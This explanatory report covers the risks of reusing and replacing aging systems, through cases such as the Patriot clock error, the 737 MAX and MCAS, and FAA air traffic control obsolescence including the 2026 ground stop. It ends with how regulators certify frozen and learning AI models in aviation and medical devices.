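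GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to the way the computer measured time. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001…, which repeats for ever, and the computer kept only 23 digits after the point. Keeping 23 binary digits means multiplying by 2²³, which is 8,388,608, and dropping any fraction:

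0.1 × 8,388,608 = 838,860.8, which becomes 838,860

The computer therefore lost 0.8 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.000000095 seconds, on every tick. One hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, and

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels about 575 metres in that time at the speed GAO states, 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second). But GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies about 2,000 metres per second.

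The radar saved work by predicting where a missile would appear next and examining only a small area, called the range gate, around that point. Army officials said the system would lose its target if this area shifted by half or more, which happened after about 20 hours of operation.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres), from GAO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
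| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The computer scientist Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that an inaccurate clock does not fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times contain the same error, subtracting one from the other nearly removes it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres.

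Skeel says that the errors stopped cancelling because programmers adapting the 20-year-old software to faster targets added a more accurate time conversion but did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The program could then subtract an uncorrected time from a corrected one, which left the full 0.343-second error. GAO's report does not mention this, although its investigators examined the program. If Skeel is right, the failure at Dhahran is as much a case of incomplete modernisation as of old software in a new role.

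On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their own Patriots because they feared causing a shutdown. Officials doubted that other crews ran the system for eight hours at a time, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

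Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every few hours could have kept the error small until the correction arrived. Even so, restarting might not have saved the soldiers because, according to Skeel, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Approving the Boeing 737 MAX as a changed type

Boeing had fewer technical reasons than the Ariane engineers to keep an old design, but it had strong commercial reasons. In 2011 it was losing orders to a version of the Airbus A320 with more efficient engines. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) includes an analyst's estimate that a new airliner would have cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion to put new engines on the 737.

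An updated 737 could also use an easier route to approval. Regulators approve an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and the FAA issued the first one for the 737 in 1967. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend the design's certificate. It must then show that the changes, and the areas they affect, meet the rules, while the rest of the aircraft can keep its earlier approval. The MAX was the 12th 737 derivative approved this way.

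The FAA's Changed Product Rule determines which rules apply to changes to an existing aircraft design. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the 737 MAX and the previous model. In July 2012 the FAA decided that together they made the MAX a "significant product level change", so the changed areas had to meet current rules. But a manufacturer can ask for an exception for an area that a change does not affect, or where meeting the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical.

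Boeing obtained several exceptions, the best known of which concerned crew alerts. The newer rule required that warnings reach pilots through at least two senses and that the system be designed to prevent unnecessary alerts. Other Boeing airliners met such requirements with a central display that helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing employees warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and affect pilot training. The FAA accepted that the change was impractical. Some experts believe the newer system would have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two later crashes, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the crashes.

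### How pilot training shaped MCAS

The new engines were too large to fit in the old position under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to rise when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. It also made the control column feel lighter in a required test manoeuvre, although the rules called for the force to increase smoothly. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

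Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a June 2013 email summarising a meeting about MCAS, a Boeing employee warned that stressing its novelty could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing described MCAS as an extension of an existing function that adjusted the tail.

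The first version of MCAS on the 737 MAX acted only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the air and under high acceleration, as in a sharp turn. In 2016 Boeing extended it to slower flight, where acceleration would be normal, and dropped the acceleration condition. Boeing also let MCAS move the tail about four times as far. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger it, although the aircraft carried two. A Boeing tanker with an earlier form of MCAS used both of its sensors. On the day senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

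The danger of an MCAS fault depended on how quickly pilots reacted. Boeing assumed they would recognise and counter it within about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA or the airlines about this test. Downer observes that rules can demand special care for safety-critical parts, but someone still has to judge which parts are critical.

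On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

### What investigators concluded

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. As quoted by the House committee, the panel found that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, which worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover how changes add up, how they interact with older systems or how crews respond. Boeing had given different groups fragments of information about MCAS, so it was hard for anyone at the FAA to see the implications. The panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had understood MCAS,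 they would probably have demanded a special review, which would likely have found that the tail could overpower the pilots' controls. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and evidence of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf.

The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, was harsher. It accused Boeing of concealing problems and the FAA of letting Boeing influence it too much. Both organisations had suggested that the approval complied with the regulations. The report argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulations were inadequate.

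Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and customers and described it as new. The committee largely accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence, but objected to what the company had left out. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

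The FAA said on its website in 2019 that the MAX had only "minor changes" from the previous model, which is hard to reconcile with its own decision in 2012. But in its review of the aircraft, the FAA identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as safety issues. Before the MAX could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle rose. It also required pilots to train in a simulator.

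In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny. The committee may be right about MCAS, because Boeing could have divided the information among different reviewers in a new application too. But a new certificate would have made it much harder for Boeing to keep the old crew alerts.

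In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. The act also required the FAA to improve how it assesses changed designs, and gave Boeing two years to get its remaining MAX versions approved before the modern alerting rule would apply to them. When Boeing missed that deadline, Congress let the MAX 7 and MAX 10 keep the older alerts in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

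### Checks before reusing an old design

Three fairly ordinary checks could have exposed most of these problems. Engineers can write down what the old design assumes, test it under the most extreme conditions it will face in its new use, and review every safeguard they remove or weaken.

| Case | Assumption to write down | Test at the new extreme | Safeguard to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal bias fits in 16 bits | Run the real unit's software on the new trajectory | A backup unit with the same program |
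| Therac-25 | The program never fires the strong beam without the target and filter | Correct entries at an experienced operator's speed | The hardware interlocks left out |
| Patriot | Crews restart the computer every few hours | Run it for days against targets at Scud speed | Matching clock errors that cancelled |
| 737 MAX | Pilots counter MCAS within four seconds | Give ordinary crews repeated false sensor readings | The acceleration condition dropped in 2016 |

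Written assumptions are most useful when they contain a number that someone can check. The Army warned Patriot crews about long run times but did not tell them when to restart, although the Israeli data pointed to a limit of about 20 hours. The Ariane board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits. It also recommended that outside reviewers examine the engineers' reasoning, not just confirm that the required checks were done.

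People can only write down the assumptions they notice, so testers have to look for the rest. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents have come from wrong or missing requirements, including poor handling of environmental conditions, and relatively few from coding errors. Tests based on the old requirements will miss these problems. Testers needed to simulate the new trajectory for Ariane 5, and they needed people who typed like experienced operators for the Therac-25.

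Some safeguards are also hard to recognise. Nobody designed the Patriot's clock errors to cancel, so a programmer improving one of the conversions had no obvious reason to make sure they still did. Engineers should therefore investigate minor faults, such as the Therac-20's blown fuses, before removing the parts that trip.

The people who find a problem also need to be able to delay the project or restrict the equipment's use. Boeing had its test pilot's result six years before the first MAX crash, and the Army had the Israeli data two weeks before the Dhahran attack.

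## The cost of age in parts, skills and postponed replacement

Operators need people who know the equipment well to work out what an old design assumes or why one of its fuses keeps blowing. As a system ages, both these people and spare parts become harder to find. A system that an operator keeps for safety reasons can therefore become less safe, even if nobody changes the design.

### How a working system becomes obsolete

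Obsolescence usually comes in stages:

1. The manufacturer stops making a part because most customers have moved on. It often gives notice and accepts a final order.
2. The operator buys enough spares to last until it expects to replace the system.
3. When the spares run low, technicians take parts from closed sites, buy them second-hand or copy them.
4. The people who know the system retire, and few newcomers want to learn a technology they cannot use elsewhere.
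5. Other companies withdraw services that the system needs, such as software support or a telephone line.

The second stage depends on a forecast. Suppose an operator has 200 units and each fails once in 20 years, so it needs 10 spares a year. It expects to replace the system in 15 years, so it buys 150 spares. If the replacement arrives ten years late, the operator will be 100 spares short, even if the units don't fail more often as they age. Buying 250 would have covered the delay, but 100 of them would have gone to waste if the replacement had arrived on time.

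Parts of the American air traffic control system have reached the third stage. In December 2026 FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that staff sometimes 3D-print parts for obsolete machines, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). This is fairly safe for a bracket, but a chip is much harder to copy, and in a certified system the copy may need its own approval.

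The loss of skilled people is harder to see than a shortage of spare parts. An operator may discover it only when a rare fault occurs and nobody remembers how to fix it.

### Why each postponement makes the job bigger

Suppose a supplier releases a new version of its software every five years, with a tool that converts data from the version before. An operator who waits 20 years to upgrade has to make four conversions at once instead of one every five years, and the supplier may no longer have the early tools or anyone who understands them. By then, engineers will also have connected other equipment to the old system, and each connection will need rebuilding or an adapter.

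Testing also becomes harder as the number of new parts grows, because any two of them could interact badly. Among n new parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is one pair for two parts and 45 for ten.

Operators who postpone replacement can learn from the mistakes of those who replaced first, which is part of Downer's explanation of airliner safety. They can also skip versions that turn out badly. These advantages shrink once most other operators have replaced their systems, while the backlog of postponed replacements keeps growing.

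### Air traffic control after the Advanced Automation System

The FAA has been trying to replace its air traffic control technology since the 1980s. Its first large attempt, the Advanced Automation System, was meant to give its control centres new computers and screens. IBM won the main contract in 1988. The FAA wanted the most critical functions to be down for no more than three seconds a year. By 1994 the estimated cost had risen from about $2.5 billion to about $7 billion, and the FAA cancelled or cut back most of the project. It had spent about $2.6 billion, much of it on work that it never used.

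After that the FAA bought the pieces separately. In 2000 it finished installing new screens in its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. New computers followed there in 2015, about five years late. The smaller projects produced working equipment, but other old systems stayed in place for another generation.

A second broad programme, NextGen, began in the 2000s. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that it had delivered about 16 per cent of its expected benefits after more than 20 years and $36 billion, according to Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*. The inspector general attributed this partly to a shift from transforming the system to upgrading it step by step. Small upgrades can be easier to complete but still leave out most of the benefits that justified the programme's funding.

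These failures have made it harder to fund another attempt. The Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion* reports that Senator Tammy Duckworth supported the extra money but cited both programmes when she told a hearing that lawmakers had become wary.

### The failures of 2023 and 2025

On 11 January 2023 the FAA stopped departures across the country for about an hour and a half because NOTAM, the system that warns pilots of hazards such as closed runways, had failed. Contractors had deleted files by mistake while trying to resynchronize the main database and its backup. The same error could also make a new system fail, but the software's age made it harder to protect against such mistakes and to recover quickly.

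The FAA then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. It judged 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, together 76 per cent of the total, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024). The Air Current's *GAO report confirms dire state of critical ATC equipment and infrastructure* says that all 105 of these systems lacked the spare parts, manufacturer support and maintenance knowledge they needed, and that about half were critical to safe and efficient flying.

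A system is "unsustainable" if the FAA has trouble keeping it working or if it no longer does enough, which does not mean that it is about to fail. GAO called 17 of the unsustainable systems especially concerning. It found that, as of May 2024, the planned replacements for such systems were at least six to ten years away, and four had no associated investment. Three of the systems with no replacement plan were at least 30 years old.

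Newark's outages in 2025 had a different cause. In July 2024 the FAA had moved the controllers who guide aircraft in and out of Newark from New York to Philadelphia, but the computer that processed their radar data stayed in New York and sent them the picture over telecommunications lines. The controllers lost radar and radio for up to 90 seconds on 28 April 2025, and lost both again on 9 May.

A controller told CNN that the radar feed had no backup and had failed at least twice before, according to Flying's *FAA Announces New Measures to Address Newark Airport Disruptions*. The FAA promised new fibre-optic lines, a temporary backup and a radar-processing hub in Philadelphia. Old copper wiring was part of the problem, but so was the decision to move the controllers without moving the computer, which made them depend on a long connection they had not needed before.

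### The replacement programme

In May 2025 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) describes two phases. The first covers communications, radar, weather and training systems and is due by December 2028. It would deliver new voice radios nine years earlier than previously planned. The second would replace the software that tracks aircraft and manages traffic, for about $10.2 billion excluding buildings. In September 2026 the second phase had no start or end date.

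The FAA hired the national security contractor Peraton in December 2025 to coordinate the work. The contract is worth $1.5 billion, and Peraton gains or loses fees depending on cost, schedule and quality, according to CNA's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul management contract worth $1.5 billion*. Unnamed sources cited in Ryan (2026), *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*, said that by August 2026 the FAA was considering a smaller role for the company. One source said that Peraton had done almost nothing, but that the FAA had also obstructed it. The FAA and Peraton both said the work was progressing.

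The available figures show considerable progress in some areas:

- The FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 copper lines by May 2026, GAO reports. In November its network contractor, L3Harris, said the planned move from copper to fibre was more than 70 per cent complete.
- Towers using electronic flight strips, which replace the paper slips that controllers use to keep track of each aircraft, rose from 17 in April to 21 in late August. The April count comes from FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) and the later one from FAA (2026).
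- The notice-to-pilots system moved to the cloud in April 2026, and the first phase of its replacement is complete, according to an official release quoted by Human Progress.
- The FAA plans to install 612 radars by June 2028.
- By December 2026 it had committed about $4.5 billion of the $12.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Bedford said the new automation software and a secure replacement for the communications network were both late.

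GAO found 11,389 separate project schedules for the first phase and no master schedule to coordinate them. Several teams could therefore be due at the same site without anyone coordinating their visits to limit disruption for controllers. The FAA also lacked a reliable estimate of the full cost. The Transportation Department only partly agreed with GAO's recommendations to produce a master schedule and a reliable cost estimate.

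### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 a small piece of replacement work halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stoppage since the attacks of September 2001. Bedford's account to Congress and earlier FAA statements give this sequence:

1. A telephone company was retiring an old copper line to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, so the FAA had to move the site to fibre.
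2. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a new router there, failed and stopped work.
3. He tried again on 13 November. He did not know that a fault in the fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself, and he forced the installation through.
4. The router flooded the network through a backup copper line, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
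5. Older equipment on the network became unstable, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres.

Some radios and radars kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

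The organisations involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the move to fibre. The router's maker said the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Duffy said "old legacy equipment" had failed (The Post Millennial, *Duffy says contract with company behind FAA outage can’t be cancelled*). On 2 December he asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of how the FAA had supervised it.

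Duffy's explanation is partly right. The flood was at most 250 connection attempts a second, which modern equipment could probably have handled. But the old equipment had been working until someone connected the new router. Duffy was also asking Congress for $50 billion, so he had a reason to emphasize the equipment's age, just as L3Harris had a reason to emphasize the router. Days before the shutdown, the administration had been seeking $30 billion, Texas Public Radio reports, and members of Congress questioned the sudden increase.

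Earlier installations had given little warning. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that 68 routers of the same model were already operating. By the zero-failure bound, 68 successful installations rule out only failure rates above about one in 23. L3Harris also pointed to thousands of similar upgrades, but these are good evidence about El Dorado only if the other sites had the same combination of routers and lines.

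The accident also shows how obsolescence can prevent an operator from choosing when to replace equipment. KUAF's *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop* (2026) quotes Duffy as saying that the telephone company "forced" the change. The FAA could have left the old line alone if the company had kept it running. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, Bedford called the work routine replacement, separate from the $12.5 billion programme. After the shutdown the FAA suspended installation of the new routers, so some of the old equipment will stay in service longer.

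### What the FAA kept for safety

Most of the FAA's old equipment fails the test for deliberate retention. The clearest exception is its network of radio beacons.

| Equipment | Why it is still there | Kept for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | The FAA chose a smaller network as a backup to GPS | Yes |
| Voice equipment dating back 40 years | The FAA cancelled its replacement after years of delays | No |
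| Copper lines | Crews have not reached every site | No |
| Three systems at least 30 years old in 2024 | The FAA had no plan to replace them | No |

The cancelled voice project left the FAA spending hundreds of millions of dollars to maintain the old equipment, according to View from the Wing's *After 20 Years And $40 Billion, Air Traffic Control Modernized Nothing*. Supplier lock-in also keeps old equipment in place. Duffy said he could not cancel L3Harris's contract because the company owns the communications network, so the FAA would have to build another one first.

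Safety explains part of the delay. Controllers cannot stop guiding aircraft while engineers install and test new computers, so the FAA has to keep the old ones running until the new ones work. This is a good reason to keep a system for some months or a few years, but it does not explain why a system has no replacement planned after 30 years.

### Old systems elsewhere in government

In 2019 GAO reviewed ten critical federal systems that most needed replacing. They were 8 to 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. When GAO reported again in July 2025, agencies had finished replacing only three of them. GAO also named 11 systems that most needed replacing at that point. Of these, eight used outdated programming languages, four had hardware or software that suppliers no longer supported, and seven had known security weaknesses.

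The American government typically spends about 80 per cent of its technology budget on running existing systems. That figure includes fairly new systems as well as old ones, so it does not measure the cost of age. An agency deciding whether to replace a system needs to know how much less the new one would cost to run, and for how many years. The estimated cost of the replacement can also be too low, as it was for SACCS.

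### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest's crew-scheduling software worked on ordinary days. When bad weather cancelled flights, it found new assignments for pilots and flight attendants left in the wrong place. Southwest's aircraft and crews often fly from city to city without returning to a central hub, so a cancellation in Denver can leave a flight in Baltimore without a crew several hours later.

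A severe winter storm began disrupting flights on 21 December 2022. Cancellations came so fast that the solutions from Southwest's scheduling software were already out of date when they appeared. Staff took over by hand, but they no longer knew where many of the crews were. Crew members had to phone in their locations, and some waited on hold for hours. Other large airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest eventually cut its schedule to about a third of normal to get crews and aircraft back into position.

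Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,900 flights between 21 and 31 December 2022, stranding more than two million passengers and costing the company over $1 billion. A year later the US Transportation Department imposed a $140 million penalty.

Age was only part of the cause. Southwest said the software had worked as designed but the number of late cancellations had overwhelmed it. The airline was also poorly prepared for the cold, with too little de-icing capacity at some airports. But the pilots' union had complained about the scheduling technology for years, and smaller disruptions had already exposed its limits. In early 2023 the supplier provided an upgrade that could handle a backlog of past cancellations. If it works as intended, the airline could have removed a major weakness without replacing everything.

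Manual scheduling was also a poor fallback. Southwest had people who knew how to assign crews, but they could not do it quickly enough when thousands of assignments changed at once.

### A rule for staying or changing

Keeping an old system carries a risk every year, which rises as parts and skills disappear, while replacing it carries a one-time risk that rises with the size of the change. An operator should replace the system when the extra risk of keeping it, added up over the years it will still be needed, exceeds the risk of the changeover.

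All the numbers in this example are invented. An old system has a 4 per cent chance of a serious outage this year, and that chance rises by one percentage point each year. A new system would have a steady 1 per cent chance each year. Replacing the old system now has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious outage, and each year of delay adds one percentage point. The table gives the expected number of serious outages among 100 operators in this position.

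| Years the service is still needed | Keep the old system | Replace it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 85 | 20 |

An operator should keep the old system if the service will close in two years, but replace it if the service is needed for three years or more. If the service will run for ten years, waiting five years to replace the system leads to 50 outages instead of 20.

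A manager who looks only one year ahead will never replace the system. This year the risk is 4 per cent for keeping it and 11 per cent for replacing it, and next year the figures will be 5 and 12 per cent. Keeping it looks safer every year, which may help explain why organisations with yearly budgets postpone replacement for decades.

### When several small upgrades are safer

Suppose that the same system has ten parts, each responsible for a tenth of the risk of staying. Each changeover carries a 1 per cent risk, however small it is, plus 0.2 per cent for every pair of new parts that go into service together. Replacing all ten at once therefore carries the 10 per cent risk from the example above, because

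1 + (45 × 0.2) = 10

If the operator makes one changeover a year, the remaining old parts keep adding risk between changeovers. The table does not include any increase in changeover risk over time.

| Yearly steps | Risk from all changeovers | Extra risk from old parts still in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of ten parts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 steps of five parts | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 steps of two parts | 6 | 8 | 14 |
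| 10 steps of one part | 10 | 25.5 | 35.5 |

Two steps are better than one, but ten are much worse. The interval between steps matters as well as their size. If the operator could complete the five steps at two-month intervals, the extra risk from the old parts would fall from 8 to about 1, and the total would be about 7.

Real operators do not know these percentages, but they can estimate whether new parts will work with the old ones and how long each step will take. Small upgrades lose their advantage if connecting old and new parts requires complicated adapters, or if the project takes so long that the first new parts become obsolete before the last ones arrive.

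They also have to limit the damage a small change can do. El Dorado was one radio site, but its router could disrupt most of the country's control centres. L3Harris has more than 3,600 routers to convert. If each installation had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a national shutdown, the whole job would have about a 30 per cent chance of causing at least one. Network limits that confine a faulty router to its own region would reduce the danger much more than dividing the work into smaller visits.

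### The case against haste

New systems fail too, sometimes because of an input nobody expected. On 30 April 2014, new flight-processing computers that the FAA had spent years developing and testing broke down at its Los Angeles centre while handling the flight plan of a U-2 spy plane. The system tried to check a very large range of altitudes along a complicated route and ran short of memory. Flights stopped for about an hour.

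Modernisation can also increase the number of systems that one fault can disable. CNA reports that Bedford wants to move the computers at 318 FAA facilities into a shared cloud system. That would make updates easier and leave fewer old machines to maintain. But unless the FAA divides the new system into parts that fail separately, one error could affect many facilities at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

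A tight deadline makes these problems more likely if teams shorten testing to meet it. GAO agrees that the FAA needs to move faster but warns that doing so without a reliable cost estimate and a coordinated schedule could repeat the earlier overruns. If the replacement then fails, the FAA will have to rely on the old equipment for longer, with fewer spare parts.

Better tools may make old programs quicker to understand and replace. In November 2026 the FAA gave the consulting firm Deloitte a contract worth up to $488.2 million to modernise about 200 support applications, and the agency wants to use AI to analyse and rewrite code and automate tests, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Awards Deloitte $488M ATLAS Modernization Contract*. Most of these applications do not directly control air traffic, so they are a reasonable place to try the method first.

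The main protection against a bad replacement is to keep the old system running beside it. The FAA did this with its new en route computers. When the new computers had problems at the first sites, controllers went back to the old ones while engineers corrected the faults. An operator running both systems has to pay for two sets of equipment and train staff on both. It also has to keep the two systems' data synchronized, a task that went wrong before the notice-to-pilots failure.

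Suppose, again with invented figures, that running the old and new systems in parallel costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a serious outage during the changeover from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. It pays for itself if such an outage would cost more than $250 million. Southwest's failure cost about four times that. But the protection lasts only while the old system still has parts and people who can operate it, so an operator who wants to be able to return to the old system has to start the replacement before either runs out.

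## Freezing AI models in certified products

AI developers replace their models within months, long before parts or skills run out, but an airliner or a hospital scanner can stay in use for decades. A manufacturer that builds a model into such a product therefore has to decide whether the model will ever change. The manufacturer and the operator can at least make this choice themselves, because nobody can remotely withdraw a model that runs on the operator's own equipment.

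### Frozen models and models that keep learning

During training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters until the model gives good answers on a set of examples. The manufacturer can then freeze the parameters before installing the model, or let the model keep adjusting them in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, calls frozen models "learned AI" and models that keep adjusting "learning AI".

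Regulators have begun with frozen models because their test results still apply a year later. A model that keeps learning may differ from the tested version after a day in service. If the model on each of 5,000 aircraft learned from that aircraft's flights, the fleet would soon contain 5,000 different models, and the fleet's combined service record would not apply to any of them.

Regulators cannot approve every version of a model that keeps learning in use, so they would have to approve the way it learns. The FAA says this may require new rules, such as repeated certification. In 2024 it expected research on approving these models to stay at an early stage for more than three years. It thought methods for approving frozen models in highly critical functions might be ready in three to five years.

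A manufacturer can still improve a frozen model by recording data from aircraft in service, retraining the model on the ground and releasing a new version. But each version needs its own safety evidence, which limits how often the manufacturer can release one.

### Where conventional software approval fails

Under DO-178C, developers have to trace all of a program's code to its requirements. They cannot do this for a neural network because its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers called weights, and no requirement specifies what a particular weight should be. Engineers can check that the flight computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but this does not show that the weights are right.

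Test coverage also fails as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A network has few separate decisions to exercise, because it performs nearly all of its calculations on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. That test would reveal almost nothing about which inputs the network gets wrong.

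Retraining can also alter every weight in a network, whereas editing one number in a conventional program may affect only a few functions. Developers therefore have little basis for skipping any of the tests after retraining.

| Conventional evidence | Problem with a trained model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Each line of code traces to a requirement | No weight has a requirement of its own | Records that trace each version to its data and training run |
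| Tests exercise every decision | One input can exercise the whole network | Tests on separate data that cover the intended operating conditions |
| Engineers read the code | Nobody can read the weights | Explanations of outputs, and limits on what the model can do |
| Developers retest what a change affects | Retraining can affect everything | A full retest of each version |

EASA calls the new methods "learning assurance". Developers have to show that the training data suit the job and estimate how well the model will handle inputs it has not seen. They also have to show that the model behaves the same way after they convert it to run on the aircraft's small computer instead of the powerful ones used for training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a later change of processor requires a new impact analysis. A manufacturer that freezes a model therefore has a reason to freeze the chip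 as well, and will eventually face the usual shortage of parts.

Much of the replacement evidence is statistical, so the zero-failure bound applies. Showing that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures would take three billion failure-free hours. For "major" failures, which are two categories less severe, the usual limit is one failure per 100,000 hours, and 300,000 failure-free hours would be enough. This difference is a good reason to start with less critical functions.

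### Aviation rules so far

The FAA is using individual projects to develop general rules. One early project, from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, is a function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the software falls under Level D, the lowest level with any safety objectives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets existing regulations. Such an agreement sets out how to seek approval, but the product must still meet the requirements.

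The FAA's roadmap scheduled draft policies for late 2024 and a paper on specific uses for early 2026, but gave no date for general guidance. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft certification policies.

EASA started with general guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it initially accepted only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none in software at Levels A or B. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

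EASA is updating its guidance faster than its rules. A draft published in June 2026 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and to systems that work without a person present (EASA, 2026). A developer can still freeze a model after training it this way, so the draft does not by itself allow models that keep learning in flight.

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European aviation counterpart, have been developing the missing technical standard through a joint committee since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and only for functions that the safety analysis places at Level C or below. The draft also leaves out cybersecurity and human factors.

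A first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning afterwards.

None of this would let a neural network alone control an airliner's elevators. One proposed solution is to let the network control them while a simpler, conventionally approved program monitors its output and takes over if that output becomes unsafe. The FAA asks why the simpler program should not be in control all the time if it can guarantee safety. A reasonable answer is that the backup may be safe but inefficient, for example if it always lands the aircraft at the nearest airport. If the network has no such advantage over the backup, the FAA's question is a good reason to leave the network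 out.

### Updating a medical device within limits approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has gone further in allowing updates. In 2019 it said the AI devices it had cleared typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same answer to the same input. A manufacturer that retrained one would probably have needed another review.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

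Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The approved version finds 90 per cent of bleeds on brand A scanners, and the company expects hospitals to start buying brand B. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The plan says that the company may retrain the network to read brand B scans. The patients, the purpose and the form of the answer must stay the same.
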